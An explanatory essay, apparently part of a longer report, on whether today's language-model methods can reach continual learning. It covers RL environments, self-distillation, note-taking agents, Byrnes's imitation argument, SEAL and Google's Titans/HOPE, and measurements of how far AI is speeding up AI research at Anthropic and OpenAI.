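The large AI companies expect the methods behind today's language models, perhaps with a few modest additions, to produce machines that can run a laboratory. They are mostly not trying to build an artificial mouse or a learner like OaK. People who hold this view can accept that the models don't yet learn as animals do. They think more training will make the difference unimportant, or that AI systems will take over the engineering that makes up for it.

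### The laboratories' bet

Dwarkesh Patel described the AI companies' plan in June 2026 in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, although he has doubts about it. The companies train models by reinforcement learning in thousands of environments, small simulated workplaces with tasks and an automatic check. One environment might be a copy of a software project with a feature missing. The companies are betting that a model that has practised millions of such tasks will develop general habits of problem-solving, such as changing its approach after a failure or making progress for weeks on a vague assignment. If those habits carry over to work that no environment covered, the companies will more or less have artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.

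Supporters accept that training is wasteful. Patel estimates that models learn about a millionth as much from each example as a person does. But a company pays for training only once, however much people use the model. If training costs $2 billion and people use the model for 20 billion sessions, training adds ten cents to each session. Users care about how quickly the model learns during a session, and this has improved as companies have done more reinforcement learning. Chollet's measure would penalise the training procedure heavily, but supporters care more about how fast the released model learns.

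They have a similar answer about fixed weights. Employers often say that new employees take six months or more to become productive because they have so much to learn. If a model's context could hold those six months of experience, the model could learn the job without changing its weights.

All of this depends on how well training in some environments transfers to other work, which nobody knows. Patel asks whether a company that spent a trillion dollars on environments, instead of billions, would get a general intelligence. He finds a hint that it might not in something Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told him: a model trained on short contexts may do worse on long ones. By analogy, practice with office work may not prepare a model to build a company. Patel admits that he may be reading too much into the remark, which was about the length of the text, not the kind of work.

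### Tasks that are hard to repeat

Patel's main objection starts with the observation that AI systems have improved more slowly at operating ordinary websites and programs than at programming and mathematics. A lack of verifiable rewards can't explain this, because it is easy to check whether an agent ordered the right item. Part of the reason is that models see less good visual material in pretraining, and an hour of video takes up about a million tokens of context. But Patel thinks people underrate another reason, which is that developers cannot easily have an agent repeat the same task thousands of times.

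Repetition matters because reinforcement learning compares attempts. In one common method, the model makes many attempts at the same task, and the training software gives each attempt a score:

A_i = r_i − r̄

Here r_i is the reward for attempt i and r̄ is the average reward across all attempts. Training makes the actions in an attempt more likely if its score, A_i, is positive and less likely if negative. Suppose 1,000 copies of a coding agent try to fix the same bug and 30 succeed. The average reward is 0.03, so each success scores 0.97 and each failure −0.03, and training can reinforce what the successful copies did differently. If a single agent instead spends two years building a business, there is only one attempt, so r_i equals r̄ and the score is 0 whether the business thrives or fails. Other methods can learn from a single attempt, but they still have to determine which of thousands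 of decisions mattered.

A thousand agents cannot practise the same purchase on Amazon, because the company would detect the bots and block them. Developers can build copies of popular websites instead. This takes a lot of labour, but Patel expects AI systems to become good enough at programming to do it, after which agents should improve quickly at using computers. He sees no similar way for agents to practise winning court cases, trading at a profit or running an election campaign. An agent has to do these things in the real world, where results may take months or years and nobody can rerun events with one decision changed.

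Supporters can reply that politicians haven't practised the same election a thousand times either. Politicians apply what they learned elsewhere, and supporters expect a model to do the same. Patel's argument shows that companies can't train a model directly on such work, but it doesn't show that the model's other training will fail to transfer. He has a strong case, though, that a model which learns so little from each example will struggle in fields where examples are scarce.

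### Problems that yielded to scale

The best evidence for this view comes from language research. Researchers once treated translating, summarising and working out what a pronoun refers to as separate fundamental problems, and built programs with different methods for each. Large models that learned to predict text turned out to do all three. Supporters expect more training to overcome data inefficiency and the lack of continual learning in the same way.

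Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, gives a more recent example from CORE-Bench, a test in which a model receives the code and data behind a published paper and must reproduce the results. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024, and fifteen months later they had improved so much that the test was no longer a useful measure. Reproducing a known result is easier than finding a new one, but researchers need to be able to do it, and models learned to do it without anyone inventing a new kind of learner.

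This history supports the view, but less strongly than it may seem to. A list of the problems that scale solved is persuasive partly because it omits those that remain, such as catastrophic forgetting. Language was also an unusually favourable case, because the text to learn from already existed. What a model needs to know about a particular job at a particular firm may not be written down until somebody has done the job. More computing power cannot replace that experience unless general training has taught the model to acquire it quickly.

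A more modest argument is that models can be good enough without continual learning. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quoted in Transformer, thinks that language models would transform society even if they stayed at roughly their current level and never learned continually. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* calls it plausible that larger contexts and better retrieval will be enough for any practical purpose, but acknowledges that the model itself stays frozen. Both could be right about usefulness, since a technology can change the economy without learning by itself.

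### Forecasts about continual learning

Some people at Anthropic have been more optimistic about continual learning itself. In August 2025, Amodei said the company had some evidence that continual learning was "another of those problems that is not as difficult as it seems". Sholto Douglas, a researcher there, went further and predicted on the No Priors podcast that "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026, according to gu-log's *Anthropic Researcher's Bold 2026 Prediction* (2026).

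Douglas's prediction had not come true by late June 2026. Patel still called learning on the job the next big breakthrough, and he had seen no released model that learned different things for different users by updating its weights. He describes a narrow exception in Cursor Tab, which suggests edits to programmers and keeps training on which suggestions they accept. It learns this one thing for all users at once, from more than 400 million requests a day. A single user's sessions would provide far too little data.

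The prediction runs to the end of the year, and "satisfying" could describe quite different outcomes. *Prosaic Continual Learning* predicts that models will get better at using written notes and long contexts, and that this will become quite useful over 2026 and 2027. In Interconnects' *What comes next with reinforcement learning*, Nathan Lambert expects companies to improve their models so often that it feels like continual learning. He distinguishes this from actual continual learning, in which a model notices that it failed at something and updates its weights. If good notes and frequent releases count, Douglas may turn out to be right without any model learning in the way Bing Liu described.

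Other forecasts fall in between. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, expects a major change to the algorithms behind language models, but thinks the field is only "three or four or five" big papers away from solving continual learning. Patel has become more optimistic. In June 2025 he did not expect a solution within the next few years, but a year later he sketched how one might work by the end of 2027.

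### Moving lessons into the weights

One addition that Patel takes seriously is on-policy self-distillation, which trains a model to behave as it would if it still remembered a long session. It works in four steps:

1. An agent works on a job for a long time, and its context fills with what it finds out. The model with this context is the teacher.
2. The same model without the context is the student. It attempts a task from the same job.
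3. At each point in the student's answer, the training software compares the probabilities that student and teacher give to every possible next token.
4. Training adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

The quantity to reduce is

loss = Σ D( p(next token | task, answer so far), p(next token | task, answer so far, session) )

where D measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are and the sum runs over the tokens in the student's answer. Suppose an agent has discovered that a firm's invoices need a project code. At the place where the code belongs, the teacher gives a probability of 90% to adding it and the student 5%. Training raises the student's 5% and has little effect on words about which the two already agree. Such a small, targeted change should cause less forgetting than training the model to recite everything that happened in the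 session.

The method also needs no outside reward, and it gives feedback on every token instead of a single score at the end. But if the student makes an early mistake, the rest of its answer follows from that mistake and the comparison becomes less useful. Patel mentions a possible fix, in which the teacher rewrites the answer from the error onwards. A more basic limit is that the student can learn only what the teacher worked out, so if the agent drew the wrong lesson from the invoices, training will store that lesson.

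Patel's more speculative idea is "dreaming", in which a model would write its own practice environments, based on what it had seen at a user's workplace, and train in them. He points to EfficientZero, a program that would probably beat a human beginner at an unfamiliar Atari game if each had two hours to play. It makes up for limited experience by playing dozens of imagined games for each real step. A workplace is much harder to simulate than an Atari game, and an agent that practised in a poor simulation could learn useless skills.

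Google's researchers have tried changing the network itself. Their Titans design adds a small memory network that updates its own weights whenever something surprising happens, while the main model stays frozen. Nested Learning, a later Google project, uses layers that change at different speeds, so the fast ones can take in new information while the slow ones preserve old knowledge. HOPE, a model built this way, beat standard transformers on several tests. But according to the publication Transformer, it had at most 1.3 billion weights, and the tests didn't show whether it could acquire new skills in real-world settings. Liu thinks it probably just forgets a little less. Ali Behrouz, the project's lead author, said it might be enough for continual learning, but he doubted it.

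Patel imagines how the parts could work together by the end of 2027. An agent works alongside someone for a week, who then gives it a thumbs up or down. If the week went well, training moves what the agent learned into the shared model, which then does better at similar work for everyone. The model can then try jobs slightly further from its original training. After a while, most of its improvement would come from work it did after release.

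This would be continual learning, but only partly autonomous, because the agent would gather the data while the user would still choose the work and judge it. Yejin Choi's worry about outdated safety tests would apply. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), a keynote first given at the CoLLAS 2025 conference, warns that many of the techniques developers use to make models behave as people intend also assume a single model that stays the same.

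### AI systems that do the engineering

No single model has to learn by itself if AI systems take over the work of the people who train it. Suppose a million copies of a model each work for a week, other copies pick out the useful lessons, and the next model trains on those. The series of models then learns, even though no individual copy learns anything permanently. On this view, the learner is the whole company, including its models and computers. Human knowledge has grown in a similar way, since each generation learns from the last.

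The statistician Irving John Good suggested in 1965 that a machine intelligent enough to rewrite itself would produce a better version, which would be even better at producing the next. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* describes this idea of an "intelligence explosion".

Whether such a loop speeds up depends on how quickly the remaining problems get harder. Suppose each model doubles the speed of research. If each new model also takes 1.5 times as much research as the last, the gap between models shrinks from 12 months to 9 and then to just under 7. In theory, infinitely many models would fit into four years, although a shortage of chips or energy would stop the series well before then. If each new model instead takes three times as much research, the gap grows from 12 months to 18 and then 27, even though AI is doing more and more of the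 work.

In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described the situation as "AI that improves bits of the next AI, with increasing autonomy". The company has since tried to measure this with its R&D Automation Index, which Raj describes in *AI is now building AI*. The index grades tasks from AL0, where AI has no part, to AL5, where it works without people. At AL4, where Claude "leads", a person gives a high-level instruction and supervises while Claude does most of the task from start to finish. The share of the company's AI research and development at that level rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. At AL3, Claude does large pieces of a task under close direction. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured.

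Anthropic used Claude to produce these grades. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records of July 2026, including workplace chat, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level. A model could easily overlook the thinking a person did before typing an instruction. The rise from under 1% to 26% may also look more abrupt than the underlying change, because many kinds of task could have moved from just below AL4 in February to slightly above it by August.

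In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary calls the index the clearest indication yet that AI can speed up the development of later models. That claim is too strong, because the index measures who does the work, not how fast the research advances.

In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said that by its own measurements it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system and set the priorities. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

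Neither company claims that its models can do research without people. According to Scientific American, AI systems still rely on people to set goals, design experiments and decide which changes count as progress. If AI took over only the engineering, developers would still make those decisions, and a company's models and computers would not yet be learning by themselves.

### How much faster research has become

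A better test of the argument is whether AI companies now improve their models faster. The companies' staff think so, but their impressions are not very reliable. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, reviewed part of a February 2026 Anthropic risk report that relied on a staff survey about using the models. METR found that the survey gave little evidence about the level of risk because of its framing, small sample and coarse questions. METR's earlier research had also shown that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. The reviewers added that Anthropic's argument had missed the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially long before automating all of it.

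METR later made its own estimate, working with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that by October 2026 the company was progressing about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. METR calculated a factor of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) using Anthropic's own index of test results. Growth in computing power did not explain the increase. METR attributed about 80% of it to the use of AI in research and development, but was very unsure of that share.

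This is the strongest evidence so far that AI is speeding up its own development, and METR had access to information about training and to results from unreleased models. But Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and progress during the earlier period may have been unusually slow. METR also found that researchers mostly used the models as assistants. Fully autonomous contributions did not yet drive the improvement, though there were signs that they might soon matter more.

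In informal polls, some employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. Both their estimate and METR's could be right, because of a rule called Amdahl's law. If AI makes a share p of the work k times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the overall speed-up is

S = 1 / [(1 − p) + p / k]

If AI makes 55% of the work 12 times faster (p = 0.55, k = 12), the overall speedup S is about 2. Even if AI did that 55% instantly, S would be 2.2, because the remaining 45% would take just as long as before. To go ten times faster overall, a company has to speed up at least 90% of the work.

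Some of the remaining work is checking what the AI has done. According to The Decoder, human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* cites an October 2026 report on Anthropic's workforce, which found that AI agents' working hours overtook those of human staff in March, and that by August the agents each employee directed were working six times as many hours as the employee. But agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for a person to reply. If the working hours include this waiting, the agents were active for only a little over one hour for each hour the employee worked.

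The same workforce report found that engineers were submitting about five times as many changes to the company's code as they had six months earlier. According to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*, the economists and researchers who wrote the report warned that more code isn't necessarily better code. One engineer described facing "an army of Claudes", all wanting attention.

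Anthropic has described three ways AI progress could continue. It could stall because of limits on chips or energy, but Anthropic thinks this is unlikely because it sees no sign of slowing. AI could keep making research more efficient while people decide its direction, so that a company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or more. Or AI systems could take over the research completely and build their successors. Anthropic places itself in the second scenario, in which people still choose what the models learn. Complete automation would produce a company that learns by itself, but a household robot with fixed weights would still learn nothing permanently until its next version.

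### How soon a new method might arrive

AGI could still arrive soon even if the optimists are wrong about current methods. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *New Paradigms Won't Save You* addresses people who think that AGI needs a new paradigm (a basic change in method) and so must be far away.

Alexander uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted for t years will probably last about as long again. A common version gives the chance that the wait for the next advance will last more than another s years:

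P = t / (t + s)

Researchers introduced the transformer in 2017, nine years before he wrote, so t = 9. This gives a 50% chance of an equally important advance within nine years and a 25% chance within three. For an advance as important as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the chance is 25% within about five years. He points out that people who think language models alone will lead to AGI expect it to take about that long too.

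The formula also gives a 25% chance that the next advance as big as the transformer will take more than 27 years. Alexander's own list of landmarks shows how far off the rule can be. In 1976, nine years after the multi-layer perceptron, an early kind of neural network, it would have given a 25% chance of another landmark within three years, but the next one on his list came 34 years later. In 2009, it would have given an estimate of another 42 years for modern deep learning, which by his dating arrived the following year. These cases don't refute the rule, since it only gives probabilities, but they show that it is little help in predicting any single advance. The next big advance might also solve some other problem and leave autonomous learning as hard as before.

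Alexander answers two objections. The first is that the easiest discoveries may already have been made. He still expects advances to come faster than the rule predicts, because the number of AI researchers has grown very quickly and AI systems may add to it. The second is that it took five years to get from the transformer to ChatGPT. He replies that companies spent most of that time building up their computing power, which they could now apply to a new method almost immediately. If language models stop improving, he expects companies to spend a few confused months trying existing proposals until one works.

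This is plausible for a new type of network that can train on the same data with the same chips. It is less plausible for the machine that Dupoux and colleagues designed, which would need realistic simulated worlds that nobody has built. Richard Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed founded the company Oak Lab to build agents that learn continually from their own experience. In the Sequoia Capital podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they argue that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent must keep updating its approximations of it. Sutton considers catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" and is aiming for a system with a trillion weights. If he is right, one of the proposals Alexander has in mind is already under development, but it could succeed in small experiments and still fail at that size.

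Steve Byrnes, who divides the brain into learning and steering subsystems, doubts that language models can keep building new ideas on earlier ones for years, partly because he thinks most of their ability comes from imitating people. But he expects somebody to discover a learning algorithm like the brain's eventually, and thinks it could then go from almost unknown to far surpassing people within a year or two, or less.

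His argument does not rely on machines that rewrite themselves. The human brain has barely changed since people lived on the African savanna, yet that design was enough to produce science, technology and the modern economy. Developers with an equally good algorithm could run it much faster than a brain and make a million copies that worked together. There might also be little warning. Just as a better part for a rocket engine doesn't improve an aeroplane, an important piece of the new algorithm might not improve language models, so most of the field would ignore it.

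Byrnes sets no date for the discovery, so his forecast is mainly about how fast things would move afterwards. The example of the brain doesn't fully support that speed, because people needed thousands of years and billions of brains to build the modern economy. Running many copies of the software would help a great deal, since a million copies working for one day would gather about 2,700 years of experience, provided the software could combine what they learned. But more copies wouldn't shorten an experiment that takes six months.

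## Whether context and notes can replace learning in the weights

Supporters of current methods expect a model to learn a job from its context and notes while its weights stay fixed. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a test of how agents improve with experience, covers both this and learning in the weights with one formula:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = U(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ stands for the weights and s for everything the harness keeps outside them, such as notes, saved procedures and small programs. The new experience is e, and U is the procedure that learns from it. The dispute is whether a learner can store anything in θ that it could not store just as usefully in s.

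### Six months of a job

Suppose an agent works at a job for six months, or 125 working days, and takes in 200,000 tokens a day. A person would have to read quickly for eight hours without a break to get through that much text. Over the six months, the agent would take in 25 million tokens. The largest contexts mentioned earlier hold one or two million, so the agent would fill one in five to ten working days.

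Visual input uses far more tokens than text. An hour of video takes about a million tokens, so an agent that watched a screen for eight hours a day would take in a billion tokens over the six months.

A longer context also needs more computer memory. As a model reads, it stores intermediate results for every token in what is called the KV cache, so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for each new word. According to *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Llama 3 70B, an older model from Meta, keeps 320 kilobytes for each token. At that rate, 25 million tokens would need 8 terabytes, about 57 times as much as the model's weights. Patel doesn't think this rules out very long contexts, because researchers already have several ways to shrink the cache.

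The text itself is easy to store, since 25 million tokens take up only about 100 megabytes, and an agent can search it on disk. A reader's comment on *Prosaic Continual Learning* describes a more elaborate method called recursive language models, in which the model writes short programs that search the input and pass pieces of it to further copies of the model, instead of reading the whole input. The reader reports that this improved results even on texts short enough to fit into the context. With GPT-5, the median cost hardly changed, but each job took several times as long.

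Search helps only if the agent knows what to look for. An agent that has forgotten that a firm's invoices need a project code has no reason to search for one.

### Notes that a model learns to write

*Prosaic Continual Learning* proposes dealing with this problem by having the agent keep two kinds of notes. Short "memories" always stay in the context, while detailed documentation stays on disk until the agent needs it. In the essay's example, the context holds a million tokens and the current task takes up half of it. If the agent does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of memories after each, the other half fills up in 50 days.

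To last 125 days, the memories could grow by at most 4,000 tokens a day, or 2% of the 200,000 that the agent in the earlier example takes in daily. According to the essay, this compression is realistic because most memories could point to the documentation. Each new model would inherit the old notes and shorten them further.

Good notes are hard to write, though. The model has to identify what information it has that a fresh copy would lack, and predict how that copy will respond to a few words of advice. It also has to learn when to ignore notes. According to the essay, the model Kimi K2.5 keeps mentioning its notes when they aren't relevant.

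Developers could train for this with reinforcement learning. After a task, the model would write notes, and fresh copies would use them on other tasks. One way to write the reward is

R = average score of the later copies − λ × length of the notes

where λ sets the penalty for each token. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fresh copy scores 0.60 without notes. A 2,000-token note raises this to 0.70, and a 20,000-token transcript raises it to 0.75. If λ is 0.00002, the note earns a reward of 0.66 and the transcript 0.35, so training favours the note. The essay suggests that about 89% of the later tasks should be similar to the first, 10% unrelated and 1% identical. The unrelated tasks would teach the model not to rely on notes that don't apply. All of this is an untested sketch.

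*Continual Learning Exam* tested how well current agents do with notes and fixed weights. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 tasks, each a series of five assignments in the same job. An agent has to pass each assignment to reach the next, and it keeps its notes and saved skills from one task to another. In one task, a team makes chips based on an old version of a processor design. The agent lists which later bug fixes affect the team's chips, uses that list to diagnose a faulty counter, adapts the fixes to the old design, checks its security, and writes a notice for customers.

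The best system, Anthropic's Claude Code running Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the 600 assignments and finished 23.3% of the tasks. It had some help, because after a failure it was told which part of the work was at fault and could try once more. GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's Codex, passed 33.2% of the assignments.

These percentages make the agents look worse than they were, because an agent that fails the second assignment in a series also gets no credit for the remaining three, which it never sees. The best system finished 28 tasks and failed one assignment in each of the other 92. It passed 286 of the 378 assignments it attempted, or about 76%. To pass an assignment, an agent had to satisfy all of its requirements, which averaged about 27.

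The overall score also mixes learning with ability. An agent might fail the fourth assignment because it forgot something from the first, or because the fourth was too hard for it. Distinguishing the two would require comparing the agent with the same agent after its notes were erased. Feedback and a second try raised the median system's score by 5.3 percentage points, but some of that gain came from correcting the work just submitted, which doesn't require remembering anything for later.

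### Skills that are hard to write down

Patel doubts that written notes can pass on a skill. In an essay for Dwarkesh Podcast (June 2025), he imagined teaching the saxophone by giving each beginner a single attempt, after which the teacher would write instructions for the next beginner based on what went wrong. He argued that nobody would learn to play this way, however good the instructions became.

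He had noticed something similar when he used language models. If he rewrote a few of a model's bad paragraphs, its next suggestions improved, but the improvement disappeared when the session ended. Claude Code would sometimes undo an optimisation he had worked out with it, because its summary of the session left out the reason for the optimisation.

The second example is weaker evidence for a permanent limit, since a better summary would have included the reason. The saxophone comparison also relies on every student being a beginner. A good clarinettist could learn a lot from a page of advice about the saxophone, and a language model starts a new job with many related skills. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Zvi Mowshowitz replies that memory features and LoRAs (small sets of extra weights that developers train for one purpose) could handle the preferences Patel wants a model to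 learn. He agrees that these methods don't allow radical changes.

By June 2026 Patel was arguing more broadly that a learner benefits from having to compress its experience. People forget most of what happens at work and keep a few lessons and intuitions. He mentions people who can recall long tables of random numbers years later but struggle with abstractions and metaphors.

He illustrates the difference with Llama 3 70B. The model has 70 billion 16-bit weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so its weights hold about 0.075 bits for each training token. Its cache holds about 35 million times as many bits for each token of context. This comparison exaggerates the difference in useful information, because the cache also contains intermediate results and much of the training text was repetitive. But it shows why training might produce general rules. A network with so little room per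 token can't store every invoice, so it has to learn what invoices have in common.

An agent can also compress its experience into notes, for example by writing "add the project code" instead of keeping a thousand invoices. Patel's case for changing the weights is therefore strongest for lessons that nobody can put into a sentence, such as a video editor's sense of which clips an audience will like.

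He also thinks AI companies are wasting the experience their models get in use. He estimates that 30 to 50% of a company's computing power goes to running models for users, and hardly any of that work improves the models. Yet only real use reveals what happens inside organisations and what mistakes the models make there. He compares a model to a brilliant graduate student who gets more and more classroom case studies but is never allowed to take an internship.

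Notes would keep some of this experience for one user or firm, but the shared model would not learn from them. Updating its weights could let it learn, although firms may not want a model that also serves their competitors to learn how they work. The update would also have to work with little data, which is why Patel regards continual learning and efficient learning as closely connected.

### Byrnes's argument about imitation

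Steve Byrnes made a more theoretical argument in March 2026. He thinks a model that learns by imitation cannot acquire another learner's ability to keep learning. His main example is a deep Q network, a program that learned Atari games by trial and error. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The program changes its weights after it plays, and those changes affect what it tries and learns next. After a million steps, it may use strategies that nobody ever showed it.
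2. Suppose that a transformer trains on a record of the program's moves until it can predict them, and that its developers then freeze its weights.
3. The transformer may play as well as the program did at any stage in the record. To keep improving beyond the record, it would have to do with its temporary calculations what the program did by changing its weights.
4. A pass through a transformer can do a great deal, but it is very unlikely to reproduce a different learning algorithm, with its own network, over millions of steps.
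5. In practice, the only way to find out what the program would do after millions more steps is to run its learning algorithm. The improvement would then come from that algorithm and not from imitation.

Byrnes compares the transformer with Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction that considers every possible program and would need unlimited computing power. His table, slightly simplified, is:

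| | Ideal imitator (Solomonoff induction) | Transformer that predicts the next action |
|---|---|---|
| What it can represent | Every algorithm a computer could run | Whatever one pass through some trained transformer can compute |
| What it tries to match | The Atari program, including its weight updates | The same program and updates |
| What it approaches with unlimited data | The Atari program itself | The transformer pass that comes closest to it |

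The same applies to imitating people. Byrnes accepts that a language model can imitate both Joe today and Joe after a month of studying introductory category theory. He doubts that it can imitate the process that changes Joe, at least well enough to spend years building a field that nobody has written about.

Byrnes extends the argument to notes with a thought experiment in which developers train a model on text that contains no linear algebra, then put several linear algebra textbooks into its context. He predicts that the model couldn't answer difficult questions that go beyond the books. Each concept depends on others, so a reader can't understand a sentence about eigenvectors before understanding matrices. A student who works through the books for months can understand sentences that used to baffle her because her brain has changed. The model's weights don't change, so its own notes would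 be as hard for it to understand as the textbooks.

The structure of a transformer gives some support to this. It processes text in layers, and at each word a layer can use what lower layers computed about earlier words, but not what higher layers did. The number of layers therefore limits how many new ideas can build on one another in a single pass.

Byrnes accepts that a model can imitate a few steps of weight updating in its context, and that this might be enough to match what people learn in a minute. He also doesn't conclude that language models are stupid or that they could never lead to superintelligence. Nobody has run the linear algebra experiment, so the result he gives is a prediction.

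### Replies to Byrnes

One reader pointed out that today's models don't learn only by imitation. Reinforcement learning can reward a model for anything that works, including ways of learning that nobody demonstrated. Byrnes admitted that he hadn't distinguished clearly enough between separate claims. He also holds the stronger view that no kind of training can teach a network with fixed weights to learn for years as people do. The argument about imitation doesn't establish this view, which depends on how much a transformer can do with its context.

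Another reader replied that a model can overcome the limit on layers by writing. Each token it writes goes back in at the bottom, so a model with 100 layers that writes 10,000 tokens could perform up to a million steps in sequence. But the top layer's result returns to the bottom only as a choice of token, which carries at most 17 bits with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. The reader thinks reinforcement learning could train a model to write explanations so well suited to it that its lower layers could quickly extract a new concept from them. Byrnes doesn't believe any text could explain eigenvectors in one pass to a model that hasn't learned linear algebra.

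Neither has measured how far such explanations can go. The limit on layers makes this kind of learning look inefficient but doesn't prove it impossible.

Some researchers report that transformers can learn how to learn by training on records of other agents' progress. Byrnes suspects that these transformers only picked up good strategies from the later parts of the records. Similarly, someone who watches a friend take an hour to beat a video-game boss can then beat it in five minutes without having become better at learning. He suggests ending the records before the original agent becomes good at the game, to see whether the transformer goes on to surpass it. One reader reported a tiny experiment in which a network trained to imitate 50 steps of a simple learning rule kept learning successfully until step 100. However, the network wasn't a transformer, and it continued for only 50 extra steps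 rather than millions.

The most practical reply is that many jobs require very few new concepts. An accountant who joins a firm has to learn its rules for invoices, but already knows what an invoice is. Byrnes similarly thinks that someone who had read code day and night for 100 years could do programming tasks that take a person eight hours without learning anything new. So notes could be enough for six months in an accounts department, even if he is right that they would not be enough to invent linear algebra.

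The argument also doesn't apply to regular fine-tuning, which changes the weights. A reader of Patel's 2025 essay, who had helped write the scenario *AI 2027*, expected companies to start fine-tuning their models on recent work every week, and eventually every day. This reader gave a 50% chance that AI would learn flexibly on the job by the end of 2028, while Patel gave the same odds for 2032.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued in another comment on Dwarkesh Podcast that people's learning at work resembles reinforcement learning, since they notice when something went well or badly and adjust. Models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each example, but he thinks these differences are a matter of degree and are shrinking.

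Byrnes agrees that a system which keeps updating its own weights would count as a real continual learner. He doubts that a closed group of language models could invent useful concepts and train them into their own weights, but experiments can at least test whether the models can do the training.

### Models that write their own study material

SEAL, the system in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), writes its own training text. It reads a passage and writes a "self-edit" containing study material and sometimes training settings such as the step size. Software then fine-tunes the model on the material and tests it. An outer loop of reinforcement learning rewards the self-edits that improve the test results, so the model gradually learns to write more useful ones.

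In one experiment, the model had to answer questions about passages it could no longer see. After this reinforcement learning, training on material it had written itself raised its accuracy from 33.5% to 47.0%. That was better than it did with material written by GPT-4.1, a larger model from OpenAI. This suggests that it had learned what kind of text it could learn from, a skill that writing better notes would also require.

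SEAL still automates only part of learning. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a self-edit could in principle be any program that improves the system, including one that collects new data. In SEAL, the model chooses only the training data and some settings, while a fixed procedure updates the weights and researchers supply the passages and tests.

Nothing in ordinary fine-tuning protects earlier knowledge, as the two-weight network in the first section showed. We therefore can't infer from the 47.0% result how much of one passage the model would remember after studying hundreds of others. Fine-tuning could replace six months of notes only if its gains lasted through hundreds of updates.

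### Memory at different speeds

Google's Titans and HOPE avoid changing the whole network at once, as the previous section described. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* reports that the largest Titans model, with 760 million weights, was fine-tuned and then answered over 90% of questions correctly on a test in which the relevant facts were scattered through a million tokens. HOPE reached a similar level at ten million tokens, less than half of the 25 million in the six-month example. These tests measure whether a model can find and combine facts, which is easier than acquiring a skill.

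A test closer to learning a skill had models learn two languages with few speakers, Manchu and then Kalamang, from material in their context. With standard in-context learning, they largely forgot the first language when they learned the second, so forgetting affects learning in context as well as in the weights. Adding blocks that update at different speeds reduced the forgetting. With three speeds, the model came close to its score from learning one language alone, though the test covered a sequence of only two languages.

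On 27 October 2026, Ali Behrouz and Vahab Mirrokni of Google Research published a further step, which Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* describes. While "awake", the model holds new information in parts that change quickly. It then stops taking input and "sleeps", in two stages:

1. The model activates small groups of unused weights and trains them to reproduce what the fast parts have learned. New facts therefore don't have to overwrite old ones, and the fast parts can be cleared for the next day.
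2. It "dreams" by generating examples that mix knowledge from different subjects, filtering them and training on the ones that remain.

The researchers had the model learn to translate one unfamiliar language after another. Models using ordinary fine-tuning or in-context learning forgot earlier languages, while the sleeping model's performance hardly dropped. It also learned facts from documents better than models using ordinary fine-tuning or an earlier self-editing method. People still set the rules for training. A system that slept every night for years would presumably need some way to add or reuse weights.

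Sutton and Khurram Javed would object to the dreaming. According to Sequoia Capital, they think synthetic data is "a big mistake" and that agents should learn from their own experience. This objection applies less to SEAL's study material than to dreams, because the material restates a real passage.

### Self-distillation and forgetting

Patel favors on-policy self-distillation for storing a session in the weights. This method trains a model without the session's context to match the same model with that context. Recent results are mixed on whether this protects old skills.

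In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) applied the idea with an expert's demonstration in the teacher's context instead of a long session. The student learned new tasks better than a model fine-tuned directly on the demonstrations, and it forgot much less. It also learned several skills one after another without getting worse at the earlier ones.

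*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) used a version of self-distillation called SDPO to train a model on programming problems. It then measured forgetting by testing the model on instruction following, open-ended questions and general knowledge. SDPO balanced learning and forgetting better than GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that compares many attempts at the same task.

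Six months later, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Denser ≠ Better*, where they used SDPO for continual training. The model forgot more than it did with GRPO, and sometimes collapsed completely. They attribute this partly to a feedback loop. The teacher and student are versions of the same model, so the student can copy a small flaw from the teacher, and the next teacher then has a stronger form of it. If each round made a stray habit 10% more common, it would be nearly seven times as common after 20 rounds.

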